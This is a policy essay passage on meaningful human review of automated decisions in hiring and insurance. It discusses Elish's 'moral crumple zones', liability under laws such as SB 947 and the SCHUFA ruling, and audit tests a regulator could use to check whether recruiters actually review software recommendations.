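In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that a person in an automated system can absorb blame, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. When the system fails, the nearest operator takes the blame for events they had little control over, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

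One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its automated systems failed and the pilots had to take over. EDPS quotes her as saying that people do badly when they must suddenly step into an emergency. EDPS attributes the pilots' response partly to inadequate training, which the phrase "pilot error" tends to hide. It advises investigators to ask both what the operator did and why the system and its procedures made an error likely.

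The recruiter is in a similar position. If the software rejects a well-qualified disabled applicant, the company can point out that a person confirmed the decision. Whether it is fair to blame the recruiter depends on whether they had the time to read the application, the information to see the mistake and the authority to correct it. A recruiter who had all three and didn't look deserves some of the blame. The Uber safety driver in Arizona was watching television, but investigators also found that Uber's system did too little to make sure she was supervising the car.

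Legislators can reduce this risk by making the organisation liable, as SB 947 does. A company could still discipline the reviewer to show that it had dealt with the problem. To prevent that, the company would need to record the conditions of each review, such as the time and information available, as well as the reviewer's name.

### The case for keeping review duties

A defender of these laws can accept much of this criticism and still want to keep them, because someone who challenges a decision needs a person who can hear new facts and change the result. If software misreads a job applicant's CV and sends an automated rejection, the applicant needs a recruiter who can listen to their explanation. The Cigna patient got his blood test paid for only after an outside doctor read his file.

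That defence supports human review on request more strongly than human approval of every rejection. But a right to challenge a decision only helps people who use it, and Cigna expected 5% of patients to appeal. Rejected job applicants rarely see the other applications, so they may never suspect a mistake. Decisions about people who don't complain therefore need some checking beforehand or a random audit afterwards.

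A legal duty to review decisions also assigns responsibility. Without one, an employer can blame the vendor's software, while the vendor can say, as SCHUFA did, that its customer made the decision. The duty gives a court someone to question and a standard to apply. If it falls on an individual reviewer, that person can become a "moral crumple zone", blamed for failures they had little power to prevent. This is much less likely if the organisation has to prove that it gave reviewers the means to do their job.

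Lawmakers and courts can also strengthen human review duties. In *SCHUFA*, the court looked beyond the formal signature, the UK's test is whether human involvement is meaningful, and SB 947 blocks the decision if the reviewer can't corroborate the output. Green's evidence is a good reason to distrust weak duties, but abolishing them would also remove the legal basis for demanding better ones.

### What a regulator could measure

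To learn whether a recruiter's review has any effect, a regulator could start with the company's logs, since a signature shows only that the recruiter clicked. Suppose the recruiter spent 40 hours confirming the 8,000 rejections, or 18 seconds each. If it takes two minutes to read an application, the recruiter can have read at most 1,200 of them, which would be inadequate if the job requires someone to read every application.

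The regulator could then test how much the score affects recruiters' decisions. The company would take 800 applications that the software recommends rejecting, mix them with others, and hide the score and recommendation for a random half. Suppose recruiters invite 8 of the 400 applicants whose recommendation they see and 60 of the 400 whose recommendation is hidden. Seeing the recommendation then lowers the invitation rate by 13 percentage points, though allowing for chance, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 17 points. Across all 8,000 applicants, a 13-point drop would mean about 1,040 fewer people invited to an interview.

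This is direct evidence on the question that *SCHUFA* raises, but it doesn't show that those people deserved an interview, because the software's assessments might be more accurate than the recruiters'. A planted-error test could help settle that. The regulator could add 100 invented applications that include a required licence but are wrongly summarised by the software as lacking it, and another 100 with sound recommendations. If recruiters corrected 30 of the bad recommendations and overturned five of the sound ones, the company could not claim that its review reliably catches this kind of error. No real applicant would lose an interview. EDPS describes the same idea already in use in airport-style X-ray screening, which adds fictional threats to images and immediately tells staff whether they spotted them.

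The regulator should also find out what happens when recruiters disagree with the software. If they overrode it 40 times and managers reversed 30 of those decisions, the recruiters would need more authority, and more training in spotting errors would do little good.

None of these tests shows whether the software ranks people by the right standard. Suppose it deducts points for gaps in employment. The company could run the ranking again without that penalty and count how many of the 2,000 recommended applicants would drop off the list. If 300 would, the penalty might affect more people than a year of carefully reviewing individual recommendations. The regulator could ask who chose the penalty, what alternatives they considered and whether they knew whom it would exclude, such as parents returning to work.

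The company should also compare selection rates between groups. If 30% of women and 40% of men are selected, the difference could easily be chance with ten people in each group, but is very unlikely to be with 1,000 in each. If the vendor trains the software on recruiters' clicks, the regulator should ask the vendor to stop doing so until the planted-error results show that those clicks carry useful information.

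None of the four laws explicitly requires these tests. The tests need not be expensive for a large employer. Reading 400 applications without a recommendation would take about 13 hours at two minutes each, although someone would also have to design the test and analyse the results. A firm with 200 applicants a year couldn't get a reliable result alone, but its vendor could pool results from many customers to find out whether the screen leads people to miss errors. The regulator could then inspect a random sample of those customers for problems that wouldn't show up in the pooled figures, such as one office that gives its recruiter no time to read.
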